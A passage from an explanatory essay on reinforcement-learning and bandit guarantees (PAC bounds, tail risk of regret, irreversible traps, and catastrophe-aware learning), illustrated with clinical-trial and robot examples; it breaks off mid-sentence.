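The linear growth may be too slow to matter. Suppose the 70% cure rate of A is well established. A doctor gives B to 300 patients, then drops it for good if fewer than 210 recover and otherwise gives it to everyone. In the first hospital, she has about a 99.98% chance of limiting B to those 300 patients. In the second, she has about a 1.4 in 100,000 chance of wrongly dropping B, which gives an expected loss of 1.4 cures per million patients. Most hospitals would accept that loss in exchange for a firm limit of 300.

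The expected loss is larger when the cure rates are close. If B cured 71% of patients, she would drop it about a third of the time and lose about 3,300 expected cures per million patients.

A regret bound that holds only with high probability avoids the conflict, because it excludes the runs in which the learner settles on the wrong treatment. For the same reason, it doesn't limit expected regret, as the test with 120 patients per treatment showed.

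### Why a ln T bonus forces endless retesting

UCB1's bonus for a treatment is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the current patient's number and n is the number of earlier patients who received that treatment. While the treatment goes unused, t increases and n doesn't, so the bonus eventually exceeds any gap.

UCB1 never stops returning to the worse treatment, B, though the intervals between returns get longer. Suppose it has given B to 2,000 patients and the observed cure rates match the true ones. If nobody else gets B, its score overtakes A's at about patient 213,000, although the evidence against B is overwhelming by then. After another 200 patients on B, the same thing happens at about patient 390,000, and after 200 more at about patient 730,000.

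UBEV, the algorithm that Dann and colleagues built to show that uniform-PAC guarantees are possible, uses a different bonus. For a trial of two treatments it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln n + \ln(36/\delta)}{n}}$$

The bonus no longer depends on the current patient's number, so it stays the same while a treatment is unused. With δ = 5% and observed cure rates that match the true ones, B's score falls below 0.70 after about 1,050 patients have received B. A's score is always above 0.70, so B is never used again.

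The form of the bonus comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average can stray from its true value over an unlimited number of observations. Dann and colleagues note that ln ln n is the slowest growth that still keeps the true value within the bonus at all times. UBEV's bonus has a chance of up to δ of failing at some point, after which the algorithm might abandon the better treatment for good. UCB1's retesting protects against this error, and the Lai–Robbins bound implies that any algorithm with low expected regret must keep retesting.

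The proven limit for UBEV is far above 1,050. For two treatments and a tolerance just below 0.10, the main term in the proof is more than 1.8 million mistakes, before logarithmic factors. As with UCB1, the guarantee has an attractive form but a very large constant.

Dann and colleagues also ran UBEV on randomly generated problems with 5, 50 and 200 states, and it learned much faster than a similar algorithm with a ln T bonus. Three older PAC algorithms, at their proper settings, would not have changed their policies once in ten million episodes, even with five states. To include them in the comparison, the researchers cut the algorithms' built-in delays by a factor of 1,000 in two cases and a million in the third, which invalidated the guarantees.

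### What current PAC results cover

Jiafan He and colleagues extended uniform-PAC guarantees to learners that predict rewards as a linear function of numerical features. The standard algorithm for the simplest such problems has a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the round number, so it too keeps returning to bad actions. They instead sort past observations into levels of limited size, compute a score from each level and use the lowest. For multi-step tasks, their bound on the number of mistakes is of order d³H⁵/ε², where d is the number of features, H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the tolerance. With ten features, ten steps and a tolerance of 1 when the maximum total reward is 10, the bound is 100 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) extends the guarantees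 beyond linear predictions, with a bound that depends on how quickly observations narrow down the possible models.

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results from 2018 to 2025. For problems small enough to list every state, researchers now know that the best possible algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best total reward, for S states, A actions and H steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, coming within 1 of the best total reward would take around 400,000 episodes, ignoring constants as well. For neural networks as engineers normally train them, Steier finds that PAC guarantees are largely absent. The exceptions require extremely wide networks and very small training steps.

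The PAC definition in the survey covers only the policy recommended at the end, not the number of patients who receive a harmful treatment before then. Steier nevertheless argues that PAC guarantees suit clinical trials because it would be unacceptable to assign a harmful treatment thousands of times while an algorithm converges. A reader who sees "PAC" in a proposal therefore has to check whether the guarantee covers the final policy or the number of harmful assignments.

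The two meanings also explain an apparent contradiction. Steier writes that sufficiently tight regret results can be converted back into PAC guarantees, while Dann et al. prove that a regret bound does not guarantee a finite number of mistakes. He et al. point out that the conversion produces a new algorithm. One way to convert is to stop after T rounds and keep the policy from a randomly chosen round. That policy's expected gap is the expected regret divided by T, so an expected regret of 40 over 1,000 rounds gives 0.04. The new algorithm makes a good recommendation because it has stopped exploring, while the original keeps exploring and may make mistakes forever.

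### Learning in order to recommend

The gap of the recommended action is called the *simple regret*. Bubeck and colleagues use two kinds of trial to explain how it differs from ordinary, cumulative regret. In a trial for a severe disease, patients are treated during the test itself and a wrong treatment can do them great harm, so the cumulative regret matters. A company choosing between formulas for a skin cream tests them before selling one. How well the creams work on the testers hardly matters, but the company wants to sell the best formula, so it needs a small simple regret.

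An algorithm that is very good at avoiding losses during the test is worse, in the long run, at making the recommendation. Let f(n) be the rate at which an algorithm's expected cumulative regret grows over n rounds. Bubeck and colleagues prove that for any three or more treatments with different cure rates, none of them 100%, the expected simple regret satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D f(n)}$$

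for at least one order of listing the treatments. Here Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant that depends on the cure rates. The order matters because a learner might simply favour whichever treatment comes first on the list.

A smaller f(n) makes this lower bound larger. If f(n) is ln n, simple regret can fall no faster than a negative power of n. It falls exponentially if the doctor instead gives each treatment to the same number of patients and recommends the one with the best record.

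The proof considers the unlikely event that the best treatment fails on every patient who gets it. Its results then match those of a worthless treatment, which an algorithm with logarithmic regret gives to only about ln n patients. If the true cure rate is 70%, the probability that the treatment fails on all of these patients is 0.3 raised to a multiple of ln n, which is a negative power of n. If the worst treatment has also failed every time, the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. With equal allocation among three treatments, n/3 patients get the best one, and the probability that it fails on all of them shrinks exponentially in n.

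UCB(α), a version of UCB1 with an adjustable bonus, shows the trade-off within a single algorithm. Raising α from 2 to 3 makes it explore more and increases the main term of its cumulative regret bound by half. If the algorithm recommends the treatment it has used most, the same change improves the upper bound on its simple regret from order 1/n² to order 1/n⁴ once n is large enough.

Equal allocation gives a better recommendation than UCB only with large samples. Bubeck and colleagues found that UCB-based allocation can do better at moderate sample sizes, especially when there are many actions. With 20 treatments, equal allocation assigns 95% of patients to treatments other than the best, while UCB soon concentrates on the most promising ones. Their simulations with 20 actions, averaged over 10,000 runs, showed this advantage at moderate sizes, but the results were unclear for the smallest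 samples. When the sample is large enough for equal allocation to overtake UCB, simple regret is usually too small for a computer to register. They therefore read their theorem as an asymptotic result, and the theorem is weak evidence against adaptive allocation in a trial of ordinary size.

### Comparison with a fixed trial

A conventional trial sets its size in advance. Suppose it should have 90% power at the two-sided 5% level. That means a 90% chance of a statistically significant result if the cure rates are 70% and 60%, and a 5% chance if they are equal. The usual formula gives

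$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{0.1^2} \approx 473$$

patients per arm, or 946 in total. The 473 patients on B lose about 47 expected cures.

The test with 120 patients per treatment only has to pick a winner, and it picks one even when the treatments are equally good. At these cure rates, it picks A 95 times in 100. A trial with 473 patients per treatment also has to limit false claims of a difference. If it only had to pick the treatment with the better record, it would be right more than 999 times in 1,000.

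Over the same 946 patients, UCB1 with average luck would give B to about 240 and lose 24 expected cures, roughly half as many as an equal split would lose. But comparing 706 patients with 240 is less precise. Even a trial that fixed those group sizes in advance would have only about 79% power, and adaptive allocation complicates the analysis further.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how many patients are treated after the trial. Suppose B is the current standard and doctors will switch to A only after a significant result. UCB1 saves 23 expected cures during the trial but makes a missed discovery about 11 percentage points more likely. A missed discovery means 0.10 fewer expected cures per future patient, so the added risk cancels the saving after about 2,200 future patients. The adaptive trial may well be the better choice for a rare disease with few future patients, but the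 fixed trial would prevent more harm overall for a common disease, even though its regret during the trial is twice as large.

### Asking about serious mistakes

Counting the serious mistakes a learner will make requires first defining "serious" as a gap above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, every patient on C counts and no patient on B does. The count covers bad decisions rather than bad outcomes, so it includes a patient who recovers on C and excludes one who dies on the best available treatment. A developer concerned about deaths or collisions has to supply a limit on those events as well.

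The next thing to ask for is a number that a hospital can weigh, such as "at most 20 patients on C among the first 2,000, with probability 99%." "Logarithmic regret" doesn't give one, and "uniform-PAC" doesn't either until someone has put the constants into F. If the developer has only a regret bound, dividing it by the threshold gives a limit on the count, but that limit is useless if it exceeds the number of planned rounds. A limit that holds with probability 99% also doesn't cover the other 1% of runs, so the developer should describe how bad those could be.

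A count fixed in advance has to allow for the most difficult problem in its class. Steier describes a more specific alternative, the policy certificate. Before each episode, the algorithm uses the data so far to compute an upper limit on the gap of its current policy, valid with a stated probability. An operator can then refuse to run any policy whose limit is above the threshold. Researchers have shown how to compute these certificates efficiently for problems with a small number of states. While the limit is too high, the learner has to get more data some other way. A robot may be able to use a simulator. A hospital could keep its patients on standard care, but it would learn very little about the new treatment.

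## Average regret and the chance of a very bad run

A learner can have low average regret and still do very badly in a rare run. Suppose a learner treats 10,000 patients with either A, which cures 70%, or B, which cures 60%. In 999 runs out of 1,000, it loses 40 expected cures compared with giving everyone A. In the remaining run, it gives everyone B and loses 1,000. The bad run adds only 1 to the expected regret, which is about 41. Most hospitals would much prefer a learner that lost 41 in every run, though its expected regret would be about the same.

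A bound on expected regret only weakly limits the chance of a bad run. By Markov's inequality, the probability that regret exceeds x is at most the expected regret divided by x. With an expected regret of 41, up to 8% of runs could lose more than 500 cures, half the maximum possible loss.

### The 1/x tail

For some of the best-known algorithms, the true probability falls about as slowly as Markov's inequality allows. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins bound in the long run, such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. Let N be the number of rounds in which the learner chooses the second-best action. For normally distributed rewards, among others, they prove that

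$$\Pr(N > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

Regret is at least N times the gap, and its tail has the same shape as N's. Here ≈ means the ratio of the two sides' logarithms tends to 1 as T grows, so a probability of 5/x would also fit. The result covers every x from T^γ to (1 − γ)T, where γ is any fixed number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.25 and T = 10,000, this is 10 to 7,500 rounds. For KL-UCB the range starts lower, just above ln T.

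Most runs are much better than this tail suggests. When rewards are normal with variance 1, regret in a typical run is close to (2/Δ) ln T, and the ordinary variation around that value grows only like √(ln T). But the rare bad runs are so bad that the average of N² grows almost as fast as T. A simulation with too few runs can miss them and show a small average and spread.

### How an unlucky start turns into a bad run

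Very large regret usually starts when the best action does badly in its first few trials. The algorithm then seldom tries it again, so the mistake lasts a long time.

KL-UCB scores each treatment by the highest cure rate that is still plausible given its record. If A has failed on all m of its patients so far, its score before patient t is about 1 − t^(−1/m). B's score settles slightly above its true cure rate of 0.60. A's score reaches 0.60 at about patient 2.5^m, so each further failure makes the wait for A's next patient roughly 2.5 times as long. After ten failures, if B's observed cure rate is close to its true rate, A is next given at about patient 15,000, so in a trial of 10,000, everyone except those ten patients would receive B.

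The probability of ten failures in a row on A is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. In a longer trial, it takes about ln T / ln 2.5 failures in a row to keep A out of use, which has probability T^(−1.31). This rough calculation gives the same exponent as Fan and Glynn's theorem for KL-UCB with yes/no outcomes. The tail is lighter than 1/x, but the chance of a very bad run still falls only as a power of T. The exponent gets closer to −1 as the cure rates get closer together, and would be −1.03 if B cured 69% of patients.

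Normally distributed outcomes have no worst possible value, so a single terrible result can do the same damage. If A's first result is about 4.3 standard deviations below B's average, A's score stays below B's for 10,000 rounds. The probability of a first result bad enough to keep A's score below B's for T rounds falls roughly like 1/T, whatever the gap between their averages.

Fan and Glynn call the condition behind the 1/x tail "discrimination equivalence". Each result from a hypothetical third treatment, worse than both A and B, provides some evidence that it is not A and some evidence that it is not B. The condition holds if the ratio of these two amounts gets as close as desired to 1 when the third treatment is bad enough. Normally distributed rewards satisfy it, and so do continuous rewards that have a lower limit but almost never hit it exactly. Yes/no outcomes do not, because even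 a treatment that never works provides 1.31 times as much evidence against a cure rate of 70% as it does against one of 60%.

Bad runs rarely come from overrating B. B's observed cure rate would have to stay inflated over thousands of patients, and the probability of this falls exponentially with their number. Fan and Glynn prove that if the learner has chosen an inferior action very often, that action's observed average is almost certainly close to its true mean. B's record therefore looks normal in a bad run, and the warning sign is another treatment with a poor record based on very few patients.

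Fan and Glynn checked these predictions by simulation. They ran KL-UCB on two actions with normally distributed rewards, with averages of 0.1 and 0 and a variance of 1, and estimated the probability that the worse action was chosen in at least 80% of the rounds. As T increased, the exponent of this probability approached the predicted −1. For yes/no rewards, they compared a success rate of 40% with 47.5% over 10,000 rounds, 50% over 5,000 and 52.5% over 3,400. The exponents were close to the predicted −1.26, −1.36 and −1.46, so the theory describes even runs of a few thousand rounds fairly well.

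These exact results apply to families of rewards described by a single number, such as the average. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend the analysis to much broader classes, using a generalised version of KL-UCB. They prove that the chance of choosing an action more than x times is at most about 1/x for the second-best action and 1/x² for the third-best.

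How much lighter the tail can be depends on the class:

- If the rewards satisfy discrimination equivalence, the tail is exactly 1/x on the logarithmic scale.
- If the rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, such as a pain score from 0 to 10, Panda and Agrawal give an exact exponent, and the tail can be lighter than 1/x.
- If the rewards can take any value in a known range, or if the designer knows only a limit on one of their moments (such as the average square), 1/x is an upper limit. Neither class satisfies discrimination equivalence, so the true tail may be lighter, but nobody has yet found the exact rate.

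### When the model of the rewards is wrong

The results so far assume that the algorithm has the right model of the rewards. KL-UCB for normal rewards needs their variance as an input. Fan and Glynn prove that if the designer enters σ² and the true variance is σ₀², the tail exponent becomes −σ²/σ₀². When σ₀² is larger than σ², the algorithm's bonuses are too narrow, and it takes less bad luck for the algorithm to stop choosing the best action.

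Once the exponent is above −1, expected regret is no longer logarithmic. For example, if the learner chooses wrongly in most rounds with probability about T^(−0.25), those runs alone add about T^0.75 to the expected regret. As the true variance increases, the growth gets closer to linear.

Correlation between successive results has a similar effect, even when the assumed variance is correct. Suppose A cures 80% of patients and B 70%, but A's outcomes come in streaks, for example because consecutive patients share a surgical team. A patient on A recovers with probability 85% if the previous patient on A did, and with probability 60% otherwise. The overall cure rate is still 80%, but the chance of another failure after a failure is 40% instead of 20%, so a long run of early failures is much more likely.

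| Rewards | Tail exponent | 10,000 to that power | Expected regret grows about like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance as assumed | −1 | 1 in 10,000 | ln T |
| Normal, variance twice as large | −0.5 | 1 in 100 | T^0.5 |
| Normal, variance four times as large | −0.25 | 1 in 10 | T^0.75 |
| Normal, correlation of 0.5 between successive results | −0.33 | 1 in 22 | T^0.67 |
| Cures at 80% and 70%, independent | −1.34 | 1 in 230,000 | ln T |
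| Cures at 80% and 70%, in streaks | −0.76 | 1 in 1,100 | T^0.24 |

The third column shows the order of magnitude of the chance that most of 10,000 rounds go wrong, leaving out factors that vary more slowly than a power of T. For correlated normal rewards, Fan and Glynn prove only that the tail is at least this heavy, but the exponents in their simulations were close to the formula's values. They also assume that the state behind a treatment's streak changes only when the learner uses that treatment, which may not hold for real patients or machines.

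Leaving the variance out of the algorithm does not solve the problem. Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bandit algorithms* that no algorithm can have logarithmic regret if its regret must also grow more slowly than every positive power of T for rewards of any range or variance. The difficulty is that an action that looks inferior might have an enormous benefit once in a million uses, and ordinary data can hardly rule this out. The theorem does not apply when the outcome is cure or no cure, because the range is known. It can apply to treatment costs or a robot's energy use when the designer does not know a reliable limit.

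Ashutosh and colleagues show that allowing regret to grow slightly faster than logarithmically is enough to restore robustness to an unknown variance. Their R-UCB algorithm multiplies the ln t inside the UCB bonus by a function f(t) that grows without limit but more slowly than any power of t. For rewards with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, its regret per inferior action is at most 4f(t)(ln t)/Δ + 4Δ, but this bound holds only after a number of rounds that depends on the unknown variance. A slower-growing f improves the long-run rate but makes the bound take effect later, which may be after a short trial has ended. Building a rough estimate of the variance into f can make the bound take effect sooner without losing the robustness.

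### Lighter tails and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to explore more. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB so that it explores 1 + b times as much, for any chosen b above 0. The tail exponent is then −(1 + b) or lower, and the expected regret is 1 + b times as large in the long run. With b = 1, the Lai–Robbins formula for A and B at 10,000 patients gives 82 lost cures instead of 41, and the tail exponent falls from −1.31 to −2.63. Fan and Glynn also prove that any algorithm with an exponent of −(1 + b) on every problem in a class must have at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins regret.

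The extra exploration also protects against a wrong model. For normally distributed rewards, expected regret stays logarithmic if the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed variance. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with correlated rewards, Fan and Glynn increased the exploration to match the correlation and aimed for an exponent of about −1.1. The exponents they got were slightly below that for correlations of up to 0.45, but they have no proof for this case.

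UCB1 already has a large safety margin of this kind. For outcomes between 0 and 1, its bonus corresponds to 1 + b = 4 in Fan and Glynn's formula for normal rewards, which gives a tail exponent of −4 or lower. The larger constant in UCB1's regret is therefore partly in exchange for a much smaller chance of a very bad run, and choosing the algorithm with the lowest expected regret would give up this protection.

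Even so, if an algorithm's expected regret is logarithmic on every problem, there are problems on which its chance of linear regret falls no faster than some power of T, as Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) prove in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*. If the designer badly underestimates the noise, worst-case expected regret becomes almost linear.

Their alternative gives up the logarithmic rate. It replaces the usual UCB bonus, which is proportional to √(ln T / n), with

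$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\eta\, T \ln T}}{n}$$

where n is the number of times the learner has chosen the action, σ measures the noise and η is a setting chosen by the designer. This bonus is larger than the usual one by a factor of √(T/n), so an action with few trials gets a very large bonus. Under the usual bonus, bad luck of about √(ln T) standard deviations can put the best action out of use after any number of trials, even one. The new bonus requires far worse luck early on. Later the bonus shrinks faster, but by then the averages are reliable.

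With K actions, the probability that a refined version of the policy has regret above x is about exp(−x/√(KT)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The chance of linear regret therefore falls like exp(−√T), which is faster than any power of T. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that no policy with worst-case expected regret of order √T, up to logarithms, can improve on this rate. However, the refined policy's expected regret is of order √(T ln T) instead of ln T.

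For yes/no outcomes σ can be 0.5, and the theorem on expected regret requires η to be at least 4. With η = 4 and average luck, the UCB form of the policy would give B to about 2,200 of 10,000 patients and lose about 220 cures, compared with 88 for UCB1. The proven tail bound gives no useful limit on losses in the A and B example for 10,000 patients. For a million patients, it limits the chance of losing more than 50,000 cures to about 1 in 93,000.

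The policy loses far fewer cures with a smaller η. With η = 0.04, the same calculation gives a loss of about 29 cures in 10,000 patients. The tail still falls exponentially for any positive η, but the proven constants get worse as η shrinks.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues also simulated the policies over 500 rounds, with 5,000 runs for each policy and setting. The two actions had average rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, so the best possible expected total was 400. With its smallest bonus, standard UCB averaged about 350, and many runs ended near 100, the expected total from choosing the worse action every time. If one run in six ended there and the rest averaged 400, the overall average would be 350. At its best settings, standard UCB averaged 390 and the new version 393, and the new version had almost no very low totals. With four actions, standard UCB's best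 average was 369, while the new version averaged 371 with a small bonus and 310 with a large one. The new version therefore still needs tuning, despite its protection against very bad runs.

*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) shows how light the tail can be for intermediate designs, in which expected regret on each fixed problem may grow like T^β. When the designer knows T in advance, the chance of regret well above that level can fall like exp(−T^β), ignoring constants and logarithms. When T is unknown, the chance of regret above x can fall only like exp(−x^β). With β = 0.25, T = 10,000 and x = 100, the exponents are −10 and about −3.2. A trial with a fixed number of patients can therefore have better protection against moderately bad runs than a robot that learns indefinitely.

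### Testing for bad runs

As with counts of serious mistakes, an assessor should ask for a high-probability bound in actual numbers, such as "at most 100 lost cures in 10,000 patients, with probability 99.9%". Many such bounds hold only for one failure probability δ that the designer sets beforehand. The bound for the policy with the larger bonus holds for every δ at once, so it also limits the chance of even larger losses. Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that EXP3-IX, a relative of the Exp3 algorithm, also has such a bound when rewards lie in a known range.

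The developer should also report the average loss in the worst 1% of simulated runs. For the invented learner at the start of this section, 10,000 simulations would contain about ten disasters. The average loss would be 41 cures over all runs but about 136 over the worst 100. The developer also needs enough runs, because it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 event at least once.

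The simulations should then be repeated under wrong assumptions, for instance with two and four times the expected variance and with outcomes that come in streaks. Another quick test is to make A fail on its first ten patients and record when the learner next tries it. If B succeeds at its average rate, UCB1 returns to A at about patient 86, while KL-UCB does not return until about patient 15,000.

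## Checking whether mistakes can be undone

In the two-treatment trial, the better treatment stays available however badly a run goes. KL-UCB may pass over A for 15,000 patients after ten early failures, but A still cures 70% of patients when the algorithm returns to it. A robot that has walked off a ledge, by contrast, cannot try again. Researchers call a state from which the learner can never recover good performance a *trap*. Almost all regret theorems assume that there are no traps, so their bounds do not apply to a machine or a hospital that has one.

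### Where the theorems assume recovery

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two small environments to show why some such assumption is unavoidable. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while action b leads to a trap, a state where every later reward is 0. In the second, the effects of a and b are swapped. The learner makes its first choice without knowing which environment it is in. If it picks a with probability p, it enters the trap at once with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so the expected regret over T steps is about T/2 or more in at least one environment. Any theorem with a smaller bound, logarithmic or not, has to exclude one of the two.

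Bandit theorems assume that rounds are independent, which rules out traps. This is often reasonable for a clinical trial, because a failure on patient 12 does not change the cure rates for patient 13. The harm to patient 12 may still be permanent, but a death adds the same regret as any other failure to cure.

Episodic theorems assume a reset, which means that each episode begins from the usual starting position whatever happened before. If an episode has ten steps with a reward of at most 1 each, a crash that destroys the robot adds at most 10 to the regret, because the next episode starts with an intact robot. The regret doesn't include the cost of replacing the robot.

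Some papers drop the reset but change what the learner is compared with. Kosoy describes a definition of regret in which the best policy starts each episode from the state the learner has reached. A robot lying broken below the ledge then accumulates no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for this kind of regret, over broad enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. A reader should therefore check whether the comparison policy starts from the learner's current state or follows its own path from the beginning.

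### The diameter in the bound

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the learner with the best policy on that policy's own path, and they do not use resets. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In place of resets they assume a finite *diameter*:

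$$D = \max_{s \neq s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under policy } \pi\right]$$

For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second fastest on average. The diameter is the longest of these average times.

The UCRL2 algorithm keeps the set of all models of the environment that fit the data within a margin of error. It picks the model with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for that model. When the number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles, it updates the set and chooses again. This optimism is dangerous near a trap. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) explain in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm assigns the maximum reward to every state it has never visited. It therefore treats an undiscovered trap as the best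 place in the environment and tries to reach it.

For S states and A actions, Jaksch and colleagues prove that the expected regret is less than

$$\frac{34^2\, D^2 S^2 A \ln T}{g} + c$$

Here g is the difference in average reward per step between the best policy and the next best, and c does not grow with T.

A robot with two states, standing and fallen, shows how the diameter D affects this bound. While standing, it can take a careful step, which earns 1, or a reckless one, which earns nothing and makes it fall. While fallen, it earns nothing, and each attempt to get up succeeds with a fixed probability. With two actions and g = 1, the main term of the bound is 9,248 D² ln T. No learner can lose more than T, so the bound is informative only once it is below T.

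| Chance of getting up per attempt | Diameter | Main term | Informative after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 925,000 ln T | 15 million steps |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 92 million ln T | 2 billion steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.2 billion ln T | 240 billion steps |
| None | Infinite | Infinite | Never |

In the last row, the robot can never leave the fallen state. The formula still contains the logarithm, but its multiplier is infinite. A very slow recovery has almost the same effect over a limited horizon, since a robot that needs a month of repairs after a fall cannot recover during a two-week test.

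Jaksch and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on the gap, 34DS√(AT ln(T/δ)), which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same robot over a million steps, with δ = 5%, this bound is informative only if the diameter D is below about 2.5.

Better proofs have weakened the dependence of regret bounds on the diameter D but have not removed it. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves a bound proportional to √D instead of D. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) reaches order √(DSAT), up to logarithmic factors. This matches a lower bound by Jaksch and colleagues, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on D across all problems of this kind. *Dimensional regret without resets* replaces the numbers of states and actions with other measures of complexity,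 but it still requires that no action can destroy long-term value.

An infinite diameter does not always mean danger, since it can also arise when the designer lists states that nothing can reach. In a standard taxi simulation, Fruit and colleagues found that 100 of the 500 listed states were unreachable. UCRL's regret grew linearly because it kept trying to reach them, while their algorithm, TUCRL, learned normally. TUCRL still assumes the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, so it offers no protection against traps.

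Even in this harmless case, logarithmic regret can make learning very slow. Suppose a robot pushes a door that either opens once in 100 pushes on average or is welded shut, and each push loses some reward. If the door is welded shut, logarithmic regret allows only about ln T pushes in T steps. If the door can open, a robot that pushes ln T times is likely to get through only when ln T is around 100, which makes T about e^100, a 44-digit number. Fruit and colleagues prove more generally that, without prior knowledge, no algorithm can both have logarithmic regret when the door is shut and get through in a reasonable time when it can open. They therefore recommend giving up logarithmic regret.

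### Surviving the exploration

Suppose a robot must try a new movement 300 times to find out whether it is worth using, and each trial has a 1% chance of damaging the robot permanently. The chance of surviving them all is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. To have a 95% chance of surviving 300 trials, the robot would need a risk of at most about 1 in 5,850 per trial.

Keeping the number of exploratory trials logarithmic does not prevent irreversible mistakes. For two treatments with cure rates of 60% and 70%, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 44 ln T trials of the worse one over T rounds. If a robot needed that many trials and each carried a 1% risk of destroying it, its chance of survival would be about T^(−0.44), which is 4.7% at a thousand rounds and 0.2% at a million. The chance of survival still falls toward zero, but as a power of T instead of exponentially.

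A single robot also cannot safely measure its own risk of damage. Ruling out a 1% risk of damage per trial with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without damage, and a robot that did face that risk would be damaged during them about 19 times in 20. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator, physical analysis or other machines that have already failed.

With patients, by contrast, a permanent injury does not trap the learner. If 300 patients receive a drug with a 1% chance of permanent injury, about three of them will be injured, and the learner can use their results to protect later patients. The hospital has to decide whether three injuries are acceptable, because that can't be determined from a regret bound.

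### Agents that never stop exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove what happens when exploration goes on forever. They study agents that are *strongly asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every computable environment the agent's expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. An agent in a trap easily meets this standard, because nothing it could do from there would earn more reward.

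Such an agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. An option that has always failed might succeed under new circumstances, so the agent has to keep trying every option, however rarely. If some recurring situation carries at least a fixed chance of destruction, endless trying makes destruction certain. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated. By "incapacitated" they mean that, after some time, no recognisable opportunity gives it even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. In the real world, being incapacitated in this sense would be a huge loss of ability.

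The proof assumes that no sequence of actions leads to near-maximal reward forever, which is called the "No Heaven" assumption. If such a sequence existed, an agent that recognised it could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

The theorem does not specify when the destruction will occur, so a robot with a ten-year service life might well be retired first. It also does not apply to an agent whose designers have reliably excluded the dangerous options. For ordinary robots, it is mainly a warning about algorithms such as UCB1, which never stop retrying actions that have performed poorly.

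Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. The guarantee depends on the mentor knowing how to explore safely.

### Catastrophe as a very large loss

A defender of ordinary regret might reply that designers can assign a very large loss to a catastrophe, so a learner with low regret should avoid causing one. For example, designers could count a death as 1,000 lost cures.

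The penalty changes which policy is best. A treatment with a 1% chance of killing the patient would lose 10 expected cures per use, so the best policy would avoid it unless its benefits were enormous. But the learner still has to discover which treatment is deadly, and regret bounds grow with the range of possible rewards. Jaksch and colleagues state that their own bounds are multiplied by the difference between the largest and smallest reward. To count the catastrophes such a bound permits, we divide it by the size of the penalty, which cancels that factor.

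Suppose UCB1 chooses between a treatment that always works and one that always kills, with a loss of M per death. The algorithm needs rewards between 0 and 1, so the designer divides them all by M. The gap between the treatments is then 1 for any M, so raising the loss from ten to a million doesn't change the number of deaths. The expected number of deaths among T patients is at most 8 ln T + 2, which is 57 for the first thousand patients and 112 for the first million. With average luck, there would be about 11 deaths in the first thousand and 27 in the first million.

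Rarer catastrophes make the bound worse. If the treatment kills 1% of patients and is otherwise as good as the safe one, the rescaled gap is 0.01 and the bound allows 80,000 ln T uses of it. In a trial of T = 10 million patients, the bound permits about 12,900 deaths, compared with 100,000 if everyone received the treatment.

The penalty also weakens the guarantee for ordinary outcomes. With M = 1,000, the gap of 0.10 between A and B shrinks to 0.0001 after rescaling, and the bound on the number of patients who receive B rises to 800 million times ln T. If the designer keeps the narrower bonus, the theorem no longer applies, and the learner is more likely to have one of the very bad runs described earlier.

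For a trap, the right penalty is the reward lost over the rest of the run, which can be as large as T. The bound is then of order T ln T, which is more than the learner could lose.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner tries to maximise the product of its payoffs instead of their sum. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

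Suppose a learner's risk of catastrophe is 1/t in round t, starting from the second round, while a perfectly safe policy was available throughout. Measured by the sum of payoffs, its regret is about ln T, so it would count as a fast learner. Its chance of survival is

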